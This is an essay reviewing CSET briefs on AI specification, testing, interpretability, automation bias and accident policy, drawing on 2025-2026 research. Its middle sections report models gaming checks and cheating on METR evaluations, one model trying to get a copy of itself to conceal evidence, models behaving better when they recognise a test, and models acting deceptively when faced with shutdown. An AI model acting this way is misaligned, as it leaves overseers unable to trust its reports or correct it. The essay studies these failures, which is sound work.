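In *learning from demonstrations*, a system imitates people. A household robot might watch a trainer do a chore, or a self-driving car might learn from records of human driving, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving. But people can demonstrate only what they can do themselves, and developers often want machines that work faster than people or on a larger scale. Imitation also copies the demonstrators' faults. Amazon's tool, for example, in effect imitated the company's past hiring decisions.

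In *learning from human feedback*, people judge results instead of producing them. In the experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred pieces of feedback. Human labellers watched pairs of short videos of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Almost anyone can compare two attempts at a backflip, though few people can do one and fewer could define one in terms of joint angles.

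The comparisons train a reward model, which predicts the labellers' preferences by giving each video a score, r. The usual formula is:

probability that labellers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives video A a score of 3 and video B a score of 1, it predicts that labellers will choose A about 88 percent of the time. When a labeller chooses B, the training program moves the two scores closer together. Meanwhile, the robot practises whatever earns the highest predicted score.

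This makes the reward model a proxy too, and a system can game it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it. Rudner and Toner also cite research in which human ratings taught a system to summarise text. Pan and colleagues cite the same research for its finding that a system trained too hard against the reward model wrote summaries that people judged to be worse. More feedback can correct such errors once someone notices them.

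*Inverse reward design* has a system treat the designer's formula as evidence of what the designer wants and remain uncertain about the rest. Suppose the mug robot comes to a patch of wet paint, which its formula does not mention. Crossing the patch would save time worth 4 points, so a robot that simply followed the formula would cross. Now suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the designer doesn't mind and that the designer would count ruined paint as a loss of 20 points. Its expected score for crossing is −6, the average of 4 and −16, while going round scores 0. If the robot would lose only 1 point by asking the designer, it should ask, because half the time it will learn that it can safely collect the 4 points, which leaves an expected gain of 1.

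This is why, as Rudner and Toner report, the method makes systems more cautious and more likely to seek correction. The robot in the example does well only because it considers the possibility that the paint matters. If its designer had given it no way to represent that possibility, it would cross as confidently as the ordinary robot.

Rudner and Toner judged that the existing methods were too hard to apply or too expensive for many uses, and that none could guarantee that a system's behaviour would match its designer's aim. Theory gives some reason to doubt that anyone will find a general guarantee. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy is "unhackable". The proof concerns what is possible, so it does not show how often a given system will find a harmful strategy.

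The brief called for algorithms with theoretical worst-case guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes one way to provide them. Engineers would combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to specify which effects are acceptable, so the specification problem would remain.

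### Gaming in current models

Language models now game their specifications in ordinary software work. Many developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent.

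Five of their eight test settings do not involve coding. In one of these, a model that has fallen short of its sales quota can reach it only by logging invalid sales. In another setting, which they class as a coding task, a model working from a command line must summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file. The checking program, which the model can read, looks only for an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of the missing article. Instructions not to exploit the setting, or permission to give up, substantially reduced such behaviour but did not end it. Some of the settings are simple and artificial, and most of the models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. The increase after training is better evidence because the comparison holds the underlying model fixed.

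Gaming also distorts tests of a model's capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take experts two hours. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

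| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier pace of progress as one doubling every four months. At that pace, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

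None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

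Cheating rates vary widely between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but it does not show how, or whether the low rate would hold in settings the benchmark leaves out.

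### When a system learns a different goal

In all these cases the score was wrong or incomplete, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Suppose the designer corrects the mug robot's scoring formula and uses it to train two robots in an office where the mug always goes to a table by the window. One robot learns to take mugs to the table, and the other learns to take them to the window. Both earn full marks in 10,000 practice deliveries, so training favours neither. If the table is then moved, the second robot will still carry its mug skilfully to the window, but will set it on the floor.

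Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the brief's terms, the ideal and design specifications agree and the revealed specification differs from both. That is accurate, but it would also describe a robot with a jammed arm, and an engineer could not learn from it why the behaviour went wrong or what to change. Rewriting the formula would not help, because it was already correct, but moving the table during training would. If the table had stood somewhere else in 500 of the 10,000 deliveries, the window-seeking robot would have scored 95 percent and training would have had an error to correct.

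Krakovna and colleagues can count this as a specification failure because their definition of task specification includes the choice of training environment. Rudner and Toner use a narrower definition, and say in their notes that "specification" can also cover other parts of designing and training a system, which their brief leaves out. They do list unforeseen situations among the difficulties, which covers the robot's mistake but does not explain it.

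A system's good behaviour can be misleading. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of small puzzles, each with a score visible to the model and a hidden score for safety. In one puzzle, which tests whether a system lets people interrupt it, models earned high hidden scores only because they had misunderstood the puzzle. Someone who saw only their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that they accepted interruption.

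A capable model might also behave well only when it expects somebody to check. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught such faults while they were still obvious, but said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer, since they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a later model, likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a model can recognise a test, better revealed behaviour could therefore mean either that it has fewer faults or that it is hiding them, and the three levels offer no way to tell which.

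### Specification and alignment

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Many of them divide this into two problems. *Outer alignment* is the problem of stating an objective that captures what people want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Outer alignment corresponds closely to the gap between ideal and design specification. Inner alignment concerns the goal that a system has learned, which sits between the formula its designer wrote and the behaviour that people observe, and the brief has no level for it.

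Krakovna and colleagues describe a further problem, reward tampering, in which a system affects its own objective. Designers usually assume this cannot happen, but an objective has to exist somewhere, as a program on a computer or as preferences in people's heads. A traffic system that users rate could raise its ratings by giving good directions, or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. A very advanced system could take over the computer that calculates its reward. Models will go outside a test's boundaries, as agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation, although those agents were not altering their own reward.

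Rudner and Toner share the alignment researchers' basic aim. They write of achieving "close alignment" between ideal and revealed specification, and they value methods that make a system seek correction. But they do not discuss reward tampering, and their real-world examples are biased or socially harmful products whose owners could change or withdraw them. The brief thus gives policymakers a sound account of outer alignment, but little reason to suspect that a system given a good objective might still pursue something else, or might resist being changed, which could turn a specification problem into a loss of control.

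### The claim about narrow settings

In 2021 most machine-learning systems did narrow jobs such as recommending products or detecting credit card fraud. Rudner and Toner concluded that year that, until research made significant progress on conveying complex objectives, machine learning would "only be suited to narrow, tightly prescribed settings". As a forecast of how people would use machine learning, the claim failed within a year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this general-purpose chatbot partly on human feedback, one of the remedies their brief had proposed.

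Rudner and Toner could reply that human feedback was the progress they had asked for. It made models much better at following instructions, but it did not give the assurance the brief wanted, that a system's behaviour would not diverge from its designer's aim. The claim is more defensible if "suited" means reliable enough to work without close supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete its research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

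METR's tests in November 2026 suggest a reason for the unevenness, which is that models do best where a program can check the answer. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describes the overall trend, but the tests also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

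This suggests that two conditions Rudner and Toner joined, a narrow system and a task in which people can define success, no longer always occur together. Language models are not narrow, since one model can write code, translate and answer legal questions, but they still do their strongest work where people can define success. Even then, the definition needs care, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after reinforcement learning by about 300 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent elsewhere.

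People can use a chatbot for loosely defined tasks because they read its answer before acting on it, and a bad answer usually does them little harm. An agent that acts by itself removes that check, so its owner has more need to ask the two questions that Rudner and Toner recommend for any proposed use: what objective has been specified, and what perverse behaviour could optimising for it encourage?

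## Assurance through testing, explanation and human oversight

Someone who lets an agent act alone needs to know what it will do and be able to stop it. CSET calls this assurance. Arnold and Toner write that assurance fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. An organisation can seek assurance by testing a system before using it, explaining its decisions, or making sure a person can intervene.

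### What testing can prove

Engineers can test some older automated systems completely. A controller with 20 on-off inputs has about a million input combinations, and a computer can try them all. Machine-learning systems have far too many possible inputs for that, so companies often have people check a small sample of decisions. Arnold and Toner warn that a sample may show that a system behaves acceptably on average but cannot give confidence about extreme cases.

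Elementary statistics puts a number on this. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run N independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. The testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore given by:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

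The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one fails.

The trials must also be independent and come from real conditions. A thousand video frames from one drive count as closer to one trial than a thousand, because a camera that works on the first frame will probably work on the rest. Rare conditions also get few trials. If 1 percent of driving is in fog, three million trials will include only 30,000 in fog, and 30,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in fog is below 1 in 10,000. That rate could be a hundred times higher than the overall figure. Testers can run extra trials in fog, but only if they already suspect that fog matters.

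Trials without a failure are also evidence only about the version tested. Nobody can run three million new trials each time a company retrains or updates a model. Many uses can tolerate a higher failure rate, though. A company can accept a film recommender that is wrong one time in ten, but not a missile-warning system with that error rate.

### Why neural networks are hard to explain

Testing covers only a sample of cases, but someone who knows why a system acts as it does could predict its behaviour in cases that nobody has tested. In CSET's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2021), Rudner and Toner treat interpretability and explainability as one subject, covering both making sense of existing systems' decisions and building new systems that people can easily follow. They also give a legal reason for wanting explanations, which is that somebody may have to reconstruct how a decision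 was made. A job applicant may sue over discrimination, a bank customer may ask why her credit limit is low, and a soldier may have to account for his actions before a court-martial.

People can explain the outputs of rule-based systems and linear models. In a system of hand-written rules, such as a simple autopilot that lifts the nose when it drops, an engineer can look back and see which rule caused an action. In a linear model, each parameter corresponds to one input. Rudner and Toner imagine a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, and suggest that a much larger parameter for age means that age matters more in the model's predictions.

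Even in this easy case, a person has to know the data as well as the parameters, because the size of a parameter depends on the units. Suppose the model adds $1,000 for each year of age and $3,000 for each year of schooling. The parameter for schooling is three times larger, but if workers' ages span 40 years and their schooling spans eight, age can change the prediction by $40,000 and schooling by only $24,000.

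A deep neural network has millions or billions of parameters that act together, so no single parameter has a meaning like "dollars per year of schooling". Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for such a model, because researchers can see every parameter and know exactly what calculations the model performs. But researchers can't connect those numbers to the concepts people care about, or use them to explain, for example, why the model mistook a cat for a dog.

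The brief describes two tools that help a little. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to how a model classified it. In one example, a model identified a sailboat partly by the ocean around it, which might lead an engineer to test it on boats in dry dock. Feature visualisation produces pictures of what different parts of a network respond to, from lines in the early layers to textures and then objects in later ones. But a saliency map does not show what would have changed the answer, and feature visualisation does not help an operator judge whether the classifier is accurate, fair or reliable.

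Rudner and Toner concluded that it was unclear when, or even if, truly interpretable deep-learning systems could be deployed. They advised using simpler models whenever possible until then, citing a 2019 paper in which Cynthia Rudin argued for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. This is still sensible advice for a bank that scores loan applications from a few dozen figures, but it is little use to someone who needs a system that writes software or answers questions in ordinary language, because no simple model can do those jobs.

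### Do explanations help people?

CSET returned to the subject in 2025 with *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, by Mina Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and Rudner. Governments often require AI to be explainable. To learn how researchers check whether it is, Narayanan and her co-authors reviewed papers on the explainability and interpretability of recommendation systems, which often give reasons for their suggestions, such as "because you watched" a certain film. They studied published research because companies do not always disclose their own evaluations.

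CSET's executive summary distinguishes tests of correctness, which check whether researchers built a system to their own specification, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. For a film recommender that explains its suggestions, a correctness test might check that the film named in an explanation raised the recommended film's score. An effectiveness test might check whether viewers who read the explanations became better at avoiding films they would dislike.

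The review found five evaluation methods: case studies, comparisons with other systems, parameter tuning, user surveys, and operational evaluations, which test a system in use. *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025) gives the share of papers that used each method, for four of the five.

| Method | Share of papers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
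| Case studies | 88% | Correctness |
| Comparative evaluations | 63% | Correctness |
| Surveys | 19% | Effectiveness |
| Operational evaluations | 4% | Effectiveness |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers combined methods. At least half must have used both case studies and comparisons, and at least 77 percent used neither surveys nor operational evaluations. The researchers used "explainable" and "interpretable" in different ways and did not clearly distinguish them. A developer legally required to make a system "explainable" could therefore choose from many definitions and meet the requirement with a few well-chosen examples.

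Narayanan and her co-authors caution that their results may not hold outside recommendation systems, but a much larger count found a similar pattern. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to identify 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and fewer than 1 percent of the whole set reported a test with people. A keyword search misses studies that describe their participants in other words and includes papers that mention explainability only in passing, so the true share among papers that propose a method is probably higher. Hosea Siu, a co-author, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that anyone who designs something for people to understand and trust ought to test it with them.

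Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024), in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, found 124 papers that had tested explanations in recommendation systems on users, although the participants often did not resemble the systems' real users. Explanations can also mislead, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be as persuasive as an explanation of a right one. When researchers gave clinicians diagnostic advice from a deliberately biased model, the clinicians' accuracy fell, and adding explanations still left it well below its starting point.

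### Interpretability research in 2026

Interpretability research now has three broad strands. Some researchers build models simple enough to read. Others explain a complex model's individual decisions, for example with saliency maps. In the third strand, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what procedures a trained network has learned. One common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each will match a concept a person would recognise.

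Some explainability researchers doubt that these methods amount to progress. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas is unsure whether the tools let researchers do anything that would otherwise be hard, or whether any measurable claims about models have held up. He and his colleagues suspected that the useful applications might be hidden inside companies, so they surveyed researchers in academia and industry, who were somewhat optimistic about the tools. Their optimism is weak evidence, since people who work on a tool have reason to think well of it.

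Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the field never settled what an explanation is supposed to do. Methods become popular and critics then find their blind spots, but without an agreed purpose it is hard to say whether a new method is better than the old one. Narayanan and her co-authors similarly find that researchers use the basic terms inconsistently. As a result, a policymaker in 2026 still cannot ask for "an explainable model" and know what they will get. A more useful request names the user and the task, such as a loan officer who must be able to spot wrongful refusals.

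### Why people rely on machines too much

If testing leaves gaps and explanations are unreliable, an organisation may put a person in charge to catch errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants, can weaken this safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET brief, describes two common errors, which are failing to act because the system did not raise an alarm (omission) and following a wrong instruction from the system (commission).

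Kahn and her co-authors divide the causes into three levels and give a case study of each. The first is the user's knowledge, experience and confidence, which they illustrate with Tesla's driver-assistance software, Autopilot. It can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road at all times. In 2016, Tesla's then president wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with Autopilot that he missed exits while absorbed in calls and messages. Soon afterwards, a driver who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

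The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update. The update made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from the driver-assistance feature if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla gave drivers a text summary but no training. NHTSA opened an investigation into the update in April 2024.

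Kahn and her co-authors treat this case as a user-level problem, but NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Drivers misused the software, and Tesla made the misuse easy. A company will write better warnings if it blames its users, but may limit where the software works if it blames its design.

The second level is technical design, where the case study compares Airbus and Boeing. Airbus builds "hard" limits into its aircraft, which stop pilots from making changes that would damage the plane or cause them to lose control. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit. Kahn and colleagues judge that either approach can be safe if the maker applies it consistently and pilots understand it.

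Both Boeing's and Airbus's approaches have failed. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software to prevent stalls without explaining it well to pilots. U.S. investigators found that the pilots did not react as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. In 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the plane and did not recognise the stall amid the many warnings. Critics argued that Airbus's protections had left pilots too dependent on automation.

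The Air France crash fits the brief's subject well, because automation had taken away the crew's practice at the skill they suddenly needed. The Boeing crashes fit it less well, because their pilots were struggling against new software that they did not know was acting, rather than trusting it too much. Those crashes better support the brief's point about telling users when a design changes.

### Patriot and Aegis

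The third level is the organisation, where Kahn and her co-authors make their most useful comparison, between the U.S. Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. They can also identify and fire at targets without human action, though a person can halt the attack. The two services chose to use these similar systems differently.

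| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement as the default, according to guidance from 2002 | Several qualified sailors help identify a target, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Criticised for drilling by rote | Stresses that equipment can fail and that the crew is responsible |
| Accident | Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, with three deaths | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, with 290 deaths |

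In two of the Patriot incidents, the system classified coalition aircraft as threats. Sometimes it was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and its operators had learned to react quickly and trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, also blamed the system's displays and software, so the operators' trust was only part of the cause.

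Unlike the people in the Patriot incidents, who accepted a machine's wrong output, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* failed to use a correct one. The ship's Aegis system identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had warnings of an attack. They reported the plane as a descending military aircraft and shot it down.

The documents cited in the brief are good evidence that the two services treated their systems differently, but weaker evidence that this difference caused the accidents, because the accidents are few, happened 15 years apart and involved crews in very different situations. The Navy's preference for human judgement was also less complete than it looks. A 1991 training manual told crews that if an aircraft did not identify itself and time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A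 crew following this rule applies a default under pressure, as the automatic mode does.

Kahn and her co-authors make a recommendation for each level. Developers and governments should set standards for what users must understand and update them as systems change. Designers should keep to a consistent philosophy and explain any departure from it. Organisations should regularly review their policies and borrow from "high-reliability organisations", an idea from research on aircraft carriers. These steps are reasonable, but the brief has little evidence on how well they work, and Kahn and her co-authors say it was not yet clear whether Tesla's changes had helped.

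A short introductory course could also make a user more dangerous than no course, if it moves that person from suspicion to overconfidence. People with little knowledge of a technology may fear it, while people with slightly more may trust it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this pattern in national-security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. It also discusses the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people grow more cautious about trusting an algorithm as the stakes rise.

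### When the person cannot disagree

Governments often present a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a system's action or can stop it, as a guarantee of safety. Kahn and colleagues conclude that human oversight cannot prevent all accidents. Whether it prevents many depends on whether the person has time to judge the action and a basis for disagreeing with the system.

Arnold and Toner note that AI systems often make and carry out decisions in microseconds, far faster than a person can act. The Army likewise warned in its Patriot guidance that operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. An operator's approval given in five seconds adds little beyond a record that she gave it.

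Giving people more time to review an automated system's output is not enough to prevent automation bias. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers for theft and fraud because of a faulty accounting system. Kahn and her co-authors consider this a notable case of automation bias, although the system did not use AI. Post Office management had years to reconsider and substantial evidence against the software, but found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing. Arnold and Toner's fictional ambulance dispatchers make a similar mistake when they notice a strange pattern and assume the software is producing it for a good reason.

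A human overseer also needs information that the machine did not supply. If a Patriot operator sees only a symbol marked "hostile", she cannot check the label, so her approval is not an independent safeguard. A radio call to the aircraft or data from another unit's radar could give her a reason to doubt the label. A good estimate of the system's uncertainty might also help, but CSET warns operators that no method of estimating it is perfect.

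Even a well-informed person can add more errors than she corrects if the machine is usually right. Suppose a system identifies 10,000 aircraft and gets 100 wrong. An operator corrects 60 of those errors but also overrules 1 percent of the 9,900 correct identifications, which adds 99 new errors and raises the total from 100 to 139. She improves on the machine only if she wrongly overrules fewer than about 0.6 percent of its correct answers. If she can only veto an attack, her mistakes will let some enemies through but will not kill friends, so a veto over firing is easier to defend than a general duty to check the machine.

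The conditions for meaningful oversight depend mostly on decisions that designers and commanders make before anyone operates the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, argues that these conditions are largely fixed once the military fields a weapon. This probably goes too far, since the Army and Navy used similar machines differently, but training cannot give operators time or information that the design left out. The matter is pressing because the United States used AI-enabled decision aids in its war against Iran, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

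### Systems that recognise a test

All three routes to assurance assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is checking it, an assumption engineers seldom had to state. Volkswagen's engineers broke it when they programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. An AI model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone having programmed it to. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*.

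In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily act on that knowledge.

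Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests, and the researchers could not tell exactly how much.

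A model's ability to recognise tests makes estimates of its failure rate less reliable than rare failures do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90 percent of tests. Testers will see a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises every test, they will see no failures, and after three million trials the formula will put the rate below one in a million. Extra trials only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests.

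Explanation might fill part of this gap. Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that its researchers had found patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes misbehaved more. This is one answer to Srinivas's question about what interpretability tools make possible, because watching the model's behaviour could not have shown whether it behaved well only when observed. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and researchers cannot be certain they have found them all.

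CSET's definition of assurance covers systems that change their behaviour under test, since nobody understands such systems, but the methods in its 2021 briefs do not address them. Arnold and Toner wrote that an AI system might resist control, either by design or through a strategy that it learned in training. Their example, a fictional autopilot that dampens sudden movements of the pilots' controls, resists by design. By 2025 learned resistance was no longer only a conjecture. CSET noted that Toner had commented in the press on tests in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 acted deceptively when faced with shutdown or replacement.

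Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real use. They can also monitor the model after release, which could reveal differences between its behaviour in tests and in use. By then, however, the model would be acting on real accounts, files and machines, and some of the failures detected would already be accidents.

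## AI accidents as a policy problem

When a failure gets past testing and human oversight, the people it hurts are often patients, drivers or a factory's neighbours, who had no part in the decision to use AI. Arnold and Toner wrote their July 2021 brief to persuade U.S. policymakers to act on such accidents before they became common. They argue that machine learning is fragile, that organisations will build it into critical systems anyway, that markets alone will not make it safe enough, and that government policy can help.

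### The argument and its critics

Better models may not solve the problem of AI accidents. Arnold and Toner concede that later models may fail less often than the fragile ones of 2021, but organisations rarely throw old technology away. In 2021 airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, so the models of 2020 could easily be in use decades later. People also give better models more to do. If a new model fails a tenth as often but makes 100 times as many decisions, it will produce ten times as many failures.

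The critic's objection to the word "fragile" is stronger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were good at something nobody had asked them to do, whereas an image classifier confused by a sticker fails at its assigned task. This weakens the premise more than the conclusion, because an unintended break-in does harm however skilful the system is.

The industries with the most to lose may also adopt AI slowly. Arnold and Toner accept that a few sensitive sectors may keep it out for some time, and their comparison with electricity weakens their case for urgency. It took until 1925 to electrify half of U.S. homes, 45 years after Edison received the patent on his light bulb, and regulators could learn a lot from small accidents in that time. Arnold and Toner answer that leaders see large benefits and uncertain risks, and fear rivals who move faster. Their scenarios also suggest that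 AI can affect critical services whose operators never chose to adopt it. In these scenarios, a skin-cancer app reaches millions of patients without any hospital buying it, and a navigation app redirects traffic during a wildfire whether or not the fire department approves.

Companies have some incentive to prevent accidents because they suffer when their own systems fail. One of the fictional companies in the brief goes bankrupt. Arnold and Toner think pressure from customers may help, but they doubt that it will be enough. One reason is that a company does not pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a chemical maker could spend $10 million on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion disaster. The safeguard is worth $50 million to the public. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, the safeguard is worth only $5 million to its owners, so they will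 not buy it.

Government may be too slow to do better. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new U.S. workplace-safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a rule begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 might not be finished until 2034. This objection applies less to Arnold and Toner's proposals, which contain few rules. They want the government to collect accident reports, fund research, build tests and work with other countries, and they cite federal research that contributed to encryption and airbag sensors. But almost nothing they propose would force companies to do anything, except for an option to make them disclose certain kinds of accident.

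### Twelve invented accidents

The middle of the brief consists of twelve short stories, which Arnold and Toner sort by the three CSET categories.

| Failure | Scenario | What happens | Inspiration in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Cancer detector | A phone app trained mainly on northern European data misses skin cancers in Black users | An article on AI in dermatology |
| Robustness | Bus advertisement | Driverless taxis brake for Bruce Springsteen's printed face | A Chinese facial-recognition system that a bus advertisement fooled |
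| Robustness | Phantom launches | A missile-defence system fires at glare | A false nuclear alarm; the *Vincennes* |
| Robustness | Blackout, part 1 | Test data in a public feed lead software to shut down power plants | Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 |
| Robustness | Chemical controller | Damaged sensors read "safe" while chlorine escapes | None |
| Robustness | Insurgents' graphics | Painted patterns make a targeting system flag school buses | Laboratory attacks on image classifiers |
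| Specification | Blackout, part 2 | Profit-seeking software wears out turbines in a heat wave | None |
| Specification | Wall of fire | Navigation apps send drivers into a wildfire | Drivers' reports from California in 2017 |
| Specification | Chip factory | Software melts the machines to avoid later stoppages | A game-playing program; a cyberattack on a steel mill |
| Assurance | Tanker | A vision system misses debris and no one is keeping watch | A passage in Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* |
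| Assurance | Ambulances | Dispatchers let software swamp a few hospitals | Work on autonomous weapons and navigation apps |
| Assurance | Autopilot | The autopilot softens the pilots' corrections | The Boeing 737 Max crashes |

Two of the brief's twelve scenarios are military, the phantom launches and the insurgents' graphics. The other ten happen on roads, in hospitals, at sea, in the air and in industry, so the brief is mostly about public safety, although CSET studies national security. CSET also publicised an interview about the brief in the magazine *National Defense*, in which Toner still described the armed forces as an especially risky setting. The insurgents' scenario is a poor example of an accident, because they attack the targeting system by stealing its code and designing patterns to deceive it. The accidental part is that American analysts trust the alerts and order strikes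 that kill 140 children.

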